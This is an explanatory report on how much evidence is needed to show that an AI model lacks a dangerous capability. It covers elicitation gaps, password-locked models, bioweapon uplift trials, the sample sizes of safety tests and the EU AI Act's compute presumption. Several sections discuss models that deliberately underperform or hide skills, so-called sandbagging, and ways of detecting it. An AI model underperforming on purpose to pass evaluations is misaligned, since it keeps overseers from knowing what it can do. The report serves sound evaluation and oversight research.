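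This technique suits a model that can give a harmful answer but usually refuses. It is less useful for a model that may lack the skill, because making it more willing does not teach it to write a working exploit. Testers could take an exploit from a stronger model and calculate the probability that the weaker one would write exactly the same text. But thousands of other exploits may also work, so this gives only a lower bound on the weaker model's success rate.

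## What if the test failed to bring out what the model can do?

An upper confidence bound on a model's success rate applies only to the test procedure that produced it. Suppose a model fails a hacking task in all of 2,995 trials, which puts the bound at 0.1%. The testers then discover that their software erased the model's notes after every command. Once they fix this, the model succeeds in half of its next trials. The bound was valid for the faulty procedure, but as a limit on what the model can do, it was too low by a factor of at least 500. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test brings out of a model and what capable users could bring out.

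### How large the gap can be

Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and must work out each game's rules and goal by experimenting. People can solve all the games. Scores depend on how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so a score of 10% does not mean the model wins a tenth of the games.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the software that ran the benchmark's games. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When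 OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then found in its own tests that the setup had a large effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the next model's best score as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. GPT-6.2 Astra, the version released in November, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

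With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, even with no reasoning. Testers who saw only the standard results might have thought that maximum effort had brought out the model's best.

ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a fair way to compare companies' models, because all of them play through the same minimal interface. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a model lacks a capability, since an attacker will use whatever setup works best.

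Researchers had documented such gains well before these models existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared techniques by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a model's training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, Toolformer, a small model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20.

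| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |

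Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and had little confidence in any single one. Many of the techniques are now standard in AI products, so it would be a mistake to add the 2023 gains to a current model's score. The costs matter more when claiming that a model lacks a capability, because fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford to improve a model after its release.

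### Positive controls and hidden skills

Testers can check for an elicitation gap with a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. They run the whole procedure on it, with the same tools, time and scoring. If the control fails too, the procedure is at fault.

A control that is much stronger than the model under test can succeed despite a bad procedure. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, so using it as a control would have suggested that the setup worked. But a similar setup had cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by about two-thirds. A better control would be a model that has the capability but in which it is hard to elicit.

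In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind. In their terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it performs well on typical examples of a task, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability itself. If the task is to translate French words, a tester may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste in a French-English dictionary.

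The researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, mainly by fine-tuning. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and finding mistakes in code.

| What the testers had | How much of the hidden performance they recovered |
|---|---|
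| Correct examples | Nearly all, except in finding mistakes in code |
| Examples from a mediocre model | Often only part, however many examples they used |
| Correct examples from one subject | Usually as much as with examples from every subject |
| No correct examples, but a way to score answers | Most in programming and finding mistakes, less in mathematics |
| A way to score answers, but a model that produced random text | None |

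On tasks that required a long answer, one correct example often recovered most of the performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred.

When the testers had no correct examples, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This worked if the locked model already gave occasional correct answers. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few good answers to reward.

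These results are reassuring about skills that people can demonstrate, but less so about the most dangerous ones. Testers may have no correct example of a new kind of attack, and reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce when a model fails every trial. Greenblatt and colleagues also argue that the partial recovery from mediocre examples weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which Anthropic tried to bring out the model's weapons-related and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude.

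Real hidden skills may be harder to recover than those in what Greenblatt and colleagues call *password-locked* models. The researchers had trained these models specifically on the skills they hid, which may have made the skills easier to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, testers needed two to four times as many examples. Experiments with password-locked models also cannot show how much tools would add to a model's abilities.

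According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a method's success on an easily unlocked model mainly reflects the weakness of the lock, and is not meaningful evidence that the method would work on more capable models. Conversely, if training damaged the skill instead of hiding it, a good method will look bad because there is nothing left to recover.

Testers also need enough controls. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an experiment on detecting models that deliberately underperform, used ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate detection rates. Even if a procedure reveals the capability in all ten of ten controls, the exact 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 74%, so it could still miss the capability in about a quarter of such models.

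### What a failed campaign is worth

A high detection rate is not enough to make a failed search informative. Kaur measures a test's worth with two rates. One, q₁, is how often the procedure reveals the capability in models that have it. The other, q₀, is how often it signals the capability in models that lack it. If n independent runs of the procedure find nothing, the odds that the model has the capability are multiplied by:

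[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The table shows how much the odds fall for some illustrative rates.

| q₁ | q₀ | Odds divided by, after one failed campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 0% | 2 | 32 |
| 20% | 0% | 1.25 | 3.1 |

The first two procedures detect the capability equally often in models that have it. But the second also gives a positive result for 85% of models that lack it, so a failure is unusual for both kinds of model and is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Five failed campaigns with the second procedure are weaker evidence than one with the first. Kaur therefore objects to reports that give only an attack's success rate, which corresponds to q₁.

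Testers can raise q₁ by giving the model more hints. If the hints contain the answer, as the dictionary would in the translation task, they raise q₀ as well. Estimating q₀ is difficult because it requires models known to lack the capability, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Using an old, weak model could make q₀ look too low, because such a model may be unable to use a hint that a modern model would copy. When testers can't estimate q₀, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, since this understates the strength of the evidence.

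One failed skilled search can provide as much evidence as thousands of failed routine prompts. Suppose a routine prompt draws out the behavior 0.1% of the time from a risky model and 0.05% of the time from an acceptable one, while a skilled search succeeds 90% of the time on the risky model and 10% of the time on the acceptable one. One failed search is then as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as about 4,400 routine prompts without a success.

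The expert's campaign is one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the 90% detection rate already accounts for all of them. Counting 100 prompts as separate trials would divide the odds by 9 a hundred times, reducing them by a factor of more than 10^95.

Repeated campaigns multiply the evidence only if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a procedure never credits a model with a capability it lacks, but misses 10% of capable models. If each miss is independent bad luck, five failed campaigns divide the odds that the model has the capability by 100,000. But the procedure may always miss the same 10% of models, for instance because every team uses the same software and it discards the model's reasoning. Five failed campaigns then divide the odds by only 10, the same as one does. New testers should therefore bring their own tools and methods.

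Kaur notes that AI laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish the detection rates they measure with them.

### Averages and guarantees about every case

According to *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), what a tester can prove depends on whether the claim is about an average or about every case, even if the tester has full knowledge of the tasks that matter.

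Averages over known distributions of tasks are testable, however the model works inside. Suppose a regulator wants to know a model's success rate for each of several groups of users who ask different mixtures of questions. If the groups have no questions in common, the regulator must test each group separately. If their questions overlap, the regulator can draw from one shared pool and reweight the results for each group, as in importance sampling. The number of trials then grows in proportion to:

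(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of groups, ε is the largest acceptable error in any group's estimated rate, and δ is the chance that at least one estimate will be off by more than ε. V measures how far the groups differ from the best shared pool. If no group asks any question more than twice as often as it appears in the pool, V is at most 1. With δ at 5%, going from 10 groups to 1,000 would then roughly double the number of trials. Testing each group separately would require more than 100 times as many.

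A claim about every case, such as "no prompt will make this model write a working exploit", is much harder to establish. Wu and colleagues prove that *black-box* testers, who see only the model's answers, cannot in general support it without an enormous number of questions. Applied to dangerous successes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Number every possible prompt. One model never succeeds. Another succeeds only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive prompts, at a random place in the list.
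2. A tester tries T prompts, few enough that T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the list. The chance of hitting the block is then at most 25%.
3. A tester who misses the block sees nothing but failures from either model. Any estimate of the number of successful prompts will be wrong by more than M for at least one of the two models.
4. If the two models are equally likely, the tester is wrong with a probability of at least 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%. No testing strategy can therefore be right at least two-thirds of the time for every possible model.

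If there are about 1.1 trillion possible prompts, a tester could try 274 million of them and still be unable to distinguish reliably between a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds only on a block of 1,001 consecutively numbered prompts. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is a failure until the tester hits the block. Limiting the test to small, simple models doesn't help either, because a model only has to check whether a prompt's number lies between two limits to succeed on just that block.

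Wu and colleagues prove the theorem only for simple logic circuits, though they expect similar results for the neural networks behind language models. In practice, if successful prompts are that rare and scattered without a pattern, an attacker will have as much trouble finding one as the testers did. The theorem therefore matters most when someone knows where to look, or when real users' prompts happen to fall in the block.

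A password-locked model comes close to the theorem's second model. If the password is eight random lowercase letters, a tester who tries a million of the roughly 209 billion possibilities has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. But Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a hidden skill by fine-tuning on a single example. The theorem assumes that testers can neither retrain the model nor look inside it, so this result doesn't contradict it. Testers who can do either may find capabilities that they couldn't find with any practical number of prompts.

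Testers can also draw conclusions about cases they didn't try if they know how those cases relate to the ones they did. Wu and colleagues give the example of *parity functions*, which report whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if testers know that a model computes some parity function, and it computes the wrong one, they have a 97% chance of catching the error with five random strings.

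Dangerous capabilities have no such neat structure, so testers have to assume some. They might assume that any model with the capability would succeed on at least 1% of their tasks, so 299 failures are enough to rule it out at the usual 5% error rate. Or they might assume that a model that can't do an easy task will also fail harder ones. The second assumption is risky. People who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its score on puzzle games would have badly underestimated its ability in mathematics.

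### Safety margins

If testers can't rule out an elicitation gap, they can allow for one by starting protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. Davidson and colleagues propose this "safety buffer".

Testers can set a margin by estimating how much the success rate could rise with better elicitation. If they think it could rise tenfold, they must show that the rate is below 0.1% in their own test to claim that it is below 1% for users. This takes 2,995 straight failures instead of 299. But the estimate is a guess and could be too low. Better hacking tools and repeated attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate twentyfold, and fixing a single software fault could raise a model's rate by far more.

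Adding a margin in difficulty avoids having to multiply a rate that may be zero. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model that can be used to calculate this margin. It places tests on a single scale of danger and estimates the AI model's capability as the highest level at which a test detects it. This estimate is a lower bound, because the tests may miss more dangerous abilities. If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level, the chance that the estimate is too low by at least d points is e^(−kd).

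Suppose the tests' sensitivity, k, is 0.1 and capability is measured on a scale of 0 to 100. The estimate will be about 10 points too low on average, and at least 30 points too low 5% of the time. A regulator who accepts a 5% risk of false clearance should therefore clear a model only if its estimated level is at least 30 points below the danger threshold. Doubling the tests' sensitivity would cut this margin to 15 points.

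Nobody has measured k for real tests, and capabilities may not fit on a single scale. Still, the calculation shows why weak tests need wide margins. Bova and colleagues also find that without good tests for more severe dangers, the error grows as AI models improve. They recommend spending on those tests and on tests near the level of current models at the same time.

### How long a finding lasts

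A well-chosen margin still becomes outdated as models and tools improve. ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast this can happen.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | not reported |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

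The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which gives Anthropic's Opus 4.7 an even lower score, 0.18%. A claim made in May that the best models could hardly play these games was right about the test. By early September it was badly out of date, so an annual review would have come far too late.

A finding about one particular model still holds after a better model appears, but a better setup can overturn it. ARC Prize's *Results* dates GPT-5.6's low score to July 9. OpenAI published its improved setup on July 29, so for less than three weeks the score fairly described what people knew how to get from the model.

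A report that a model lacks a capability should therefore give the exact model version, the setup, the date and what would trigger a new test. Triggers include a new model, better software around an old one, a new fine-tuning method and a large fall in the price of running it. Developers won't hear about every improvement, because outsiders make many of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that all the winning solutions are open source and run offline.

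Retesting is useful only if someone can act on the result. If a new test reveals a dangerous capability, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. But a company that has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot recall the copies, so it needs a margin wide enough to cover improvements for as long as people may use the model.

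## Have published evaluations been strong enough to show absence?

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities relied on underpowered tests, and the best-known studies of AI and biological weapons have the same problem. Most of these studies are *uplift trials*, which compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. They measure the difference between the two groups rather than a single success rate, so when a trial finds no significant difference, readers need to know how large a difference it could have missed.

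### A disputed study from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants researched five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, but did no laboratory work. Graders who did not know which participants had GPT-4 scored the written answers out of 10.

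GPT-4 raised the experts' average scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, and the students' by 0.25 for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

OpenAI tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, or 50 comparisons, and applied the Bonferroni correction. It did not state the resulting significance threshold, but dividing 5% by 50 gives 0.1%. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, GPT-4 would have had to raise scores by about 1.2 standard deviations for an 80% chance of a significant result at that threshold, compared with 0.7 without the correction. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

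Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the correction because the company was asking one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls this the core objection to the study. Marcus added that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. He put the chance of that at 1 in 32 if GPT-4 made no difference. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8, compared with one of the 25 without it.

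Marcus is right about the correction, but these two results are weaker than they look. The same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the tasks are not independent. And if GPT-4 made no difference, there would still be a 17% chance that at least four of the five high scorers were in the GPT-4 group.

The strict threshold made it harder to report uplift, but it would have made it harder to report safety if OpenAI had needed to show that any uplift was too small to matter. OpenAI acknowledged that standard statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while false negatives may be much worse here.

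A reader would need an upper bound on the uplift to be reassured. If the footnote applies to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the lower 95% bound on that gain is above zero and the upper bound is at most about 1.8 points. These bounds don't show whether a gain of 1.8 points would be dangerous, and OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

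In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested what 153 people with little or no laboratory experience could do in a laboratory. They randomly gave 77 participants the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to find methods and choose materials themselves.

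The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Possible effect of the models on completion | Excluded by the 95% interval? |
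|---|---|
| Three times as many people finish | Yes |
| Twice as many people finish | No |
| The rate rises by 21.6 percentage points | Yes |
| The rate rises by 5 percentage points | No |

The last two rows use an approximate interval for the difference between the rates, which reaches about 7 percentage points. The one-sided 95% bound used elsewhere for success rates would be about 2.2 times the internet-only rate, so it would not exclude a doubling either.

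Hong and colleagues assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A trial meant to show absence would have to be much larger. Suppose the true completion rate is 6.6% in both groups. To have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling with 95% confidence, researchers would need roughly 370 people in each group, almost five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

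Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were each completed by a larger share of the group with AI than of the group without it. The same people took part in every task, so this is much weaker evidence than 21 separate trials would be. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

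The size of the uplift also depends on what researchers measure. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based work, such as answering virology questions and writing code. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. This is consistent with the laboratory result, since knowing what to do is only part of being able to do it. But the laboratory trial does not prove that AI gives novices no help, because AI had a large effect on the computer-based part of the work.

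Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded a picture. The models they used are also out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

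### Larger trials, but the same burden of proof

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, which Amazon ran with 527 participants. Non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Some participants used AI from the start, some did not use it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day.

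The study counted uplift as "material" only if at least one measure of plan quality passed two tests:

- The improvement was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.
- It was at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The measure had to pass both tests twice, once for plans written with AI from the start and once for revised plans. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and repeat tests showed no material uplift.

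This rule makes it hard to report uplift by mistake but easy to miss it. Suppose AI improves one measure by exactly 10% of its range, for both new and revised plans. In each comparison, chance will push the observed improvement below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. If the two comparisons are independent, the measure will fail at least 75% of the time. Having several measures partly compensates, because only one has to pass. Still, "no material uplift" in biology means only that the improvement did not meet the rule. To show absence, Amazon would need the upper confidence bound on every improvement to be below 10%.

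Some developers compare a new model with a rival model instead of with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of Beam was more helpful than Kimi K3 to a novice planning the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection reports that the study was not statistically significant and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. Beam could still be much more helpful than Kimi K3, and even if the two were equally helpful, both could be dangerous.

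### Kaur's audit of safety tests

Automated tests can be much larger than human trials. Kaur audited eight widely used sets of 250 to 2,100 safety questions and calculated how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would pass by giving none.

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
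| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Seven of the eight tests are large enough for harms that occur about 1% of the time, since they have at least the 299 items needed to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%. None has the 2,995 items needed for harms that occur 0.1% of the time, and a rate of 0.01% would require about 30,000 items, 14 times as many as the largest test contains.

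A test can be large enough to show that a new model's rate of harmful answers is below 1% but too small to show that the new model is safer than the old one, because comparing two models takes more data. If a developer cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the eight tests have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about 3,700 items per model.

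Kaur assumed the same rates of harmful answers for every test, so the tests differ only by size in the calculation. The tests also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless questions to check whether a model refuses too much, so it would be unfair to call it a weak test for dangerous behavior. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Several of the others measure whether a model is willing to give a harmful answer, so passing them would not show that the model lacks the ability to give one.

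The table also assumes that the items are independent, but test authors often write many items from the same template. If a 520-item test consisted of groups of 25 similar items, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the usual correction would reduce its effective sample size to about 150.

The test items may not resemble real use either. Kaur compared two of the tests with 9,089 questions from real users and found the test items about three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. A perfect score on such a test puts no upper bound on harm in ordinary use unless testers can explain why the results should carry over. But most of the real questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the tests resemble attacks.

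Kaur also reviewed nine documents about new models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one rate of harmful output in the nine documents came with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. This is evidently Anthropic's ambiguous figure for Claude 2, four prompts out of 328. Kaur calls the review preliminary. It includes no documents from 2026 and little about tests of ability, for which evaluators often publish counts.

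### Three negative findings from 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes enough detail for readers to calculate some bounds themselves. In April 2026, AISI described Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to take over the simulated corporate network, which implies that every earlier model had failed every run. The table gives the 95% upper bound on each model's success rate, for runs limited to 10 million or 100 million tokens.

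| Model | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 25.9% (10 runs) | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.1% (15 runs) | 45.1% (5 runs) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25.9% (10 runs) | 45.1% (5 runs) |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.9% (10 runs) | 25.9% (10 runs) |

An earlier model with a true success rate of 30%, the rate observed for Mythos Preview, would have failed all five of its runs 17% of the time, so the counts alone do not show that Mythos Preview was better than the models that had only five runs. The number of steps completed is stronger evidence. In AISI's paper on seven models released up to February 2026, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which suggests that those models were well short of finishing. However, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up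 to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The bounds therefore do not apply to an attacker with a larger token budget.

The institute reported that Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial system, with a limit of 100 million tokens, but it did not report the number of attempts. The upper bound on the model's success rate would be 25.9% with ten attempts and 45.1% with five.

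According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the newer version that completed Cooling Tower also took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts. Even if the April version had failed Cooling Tower in ten out of ten attempts, the newer version's three successes in ten could be luck. If both versions were equally able and succeeded three times in 20 combined attempts, the newer version would have all three successes about 11% of the time.

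Ten runs are more useful for showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. The Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts when NIST tested it on the same corporate network, and NIST concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own. One genuine success reasonably supports that conclusion, although the model's success rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 39%. If the true rate was 10%, the model had a 35% chance of failing all ten runs, and NIST might then have reported that it could not complete the attack.

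Some claims that a model lacks a capability cannot be given a statistical bound. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not contribute enough to creating new kinds of chemical or biological weapons to cross the company's threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Its September judgment that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts is just as hard to quantify, because replacing an expert is not a single task that a model passes or fails. Anthropic based its judgment on several kinds of human and automated tests, so adding up the failures would not produce a meaningful success rate. Readers can still ask which results would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion.

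### What a reader needs to see

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and civil society, and includes a three-page template for developers. The standard requires developers to explain which danger a test relates to and which results would show that the model has or lacks the capability. It also covers grading, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison with human performance, and how the developer reached its conclusion.

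Kaur's template covers fewer topics but asks for more of the statistics needed to judge a negative result.

| Subject | STREAM's checklist | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of testing | Number of questions and runs | Number of independent trials, and responses per prompt |
| Results | Summary figures, such as the mean or maximum | Exact number of harmful results |
| Uncertainty | Any suitable measure | Exact upper bound, and another that allows for clustering |
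| Elicitation | Model version, safeguards and techniques used | Type of procedure, and how often it works on a positive control |
| Human comparison | Who took part, and how they scored | Not included |

A reader needs both sets of information, including the detection rate on a positive control, which only Kaur's template requests.

Reporting on elicitation varies widely between companies. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, checked what eight developers had disclosed about it for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The group found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. OpenAI listed custom training and prompting among its techniques, but did not specify which tests used them.

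STREAM also asks developers how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed with the conclusion. These questions matter because developers often run tests under a launch deadline, when a negative result is convenient and there is little time to check whether a faulty test caused it.

McCaslin and colleagues set out to improve how tests are reported, not the tests themselves, so a developer could follow their standard perfectly and still have run only five trials. Full disclosure can also be dangerous, since example questions and successful answers might help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish its statement about them.

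## What evidence of absence do regulators and safety policies demand?

STREAM and Kaur's template are voluntary proposals. A law can require a developer to justify the claim that its model lacks a capability, and can specify in advance who loses if the evidence is poor. The European Union does both through a rebuttable presumption based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

### The European presumption

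The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

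The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the procedure for contesting the presumption:

1. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and, because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk.
3. If the arguments fall short and the company has not demonstrated its point, the Commission must reject them, and the model stays in the class.

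A company that provides too little evidence therefore fails to make its case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the company has to produce the evidence. It should send the model's benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises companies to include any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools. It will consider how far the training compute exceeded the threshold.

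Safeguards don't help a company rebut the presumption, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still presents the risk. The company's duties continue while it contests the classification. If the Commission accepts its arguments, the company must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially or when the original information proves seriously incomplete or wrong.

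The guidelines don't specify a confidence level, number of trials or pass mark. The Commission will ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The same words appear in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which presumes that the largest technology platforms are "gatekeepers". In a 2024 case brought by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, the EU's General Court required evidence that showed, with a high degree of plausibility, that the presumption was in doubt. Judges could read the AI Act the same way, but they would still have to decide how much plausibility is enough.

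In one respect, the company has an easier task than proving absence. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models, so the company only needs to show that its model is weaker. Suppose the best model answers 90 of 100 hard questions correctly and the company's model answers 75. The lower 95% bound on the gap is about 6 percentage points, so 100 questions are enough to show a difference on that test. By comparison, showing that a success rate is below 1% takes 299 straight failures. But a model can be weaker on average and still match the best models at one dangerous task.

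The procedure also gives companies a reason to want low benchmark scores, when they normally want high ones. The Commission's advice on rebuttals doesn't cover elicitation, so a company could submit results from a poor setup like the one that cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games by two-thirds. Asking for details of the model's design gives officials some protection, because they can compare the scores with what they would expect from a model of that size. If a company has to notify the Commission before training ends, it may have no finished model to test, and its whole case may rest on forecasts.

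The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes line by line. The European Commission's consolidated text of July 27 marks no changes to the procedure for contesting the presumption. The technology lobby group CCIA had complained that the proposed amendment missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new act of parliament.

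Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

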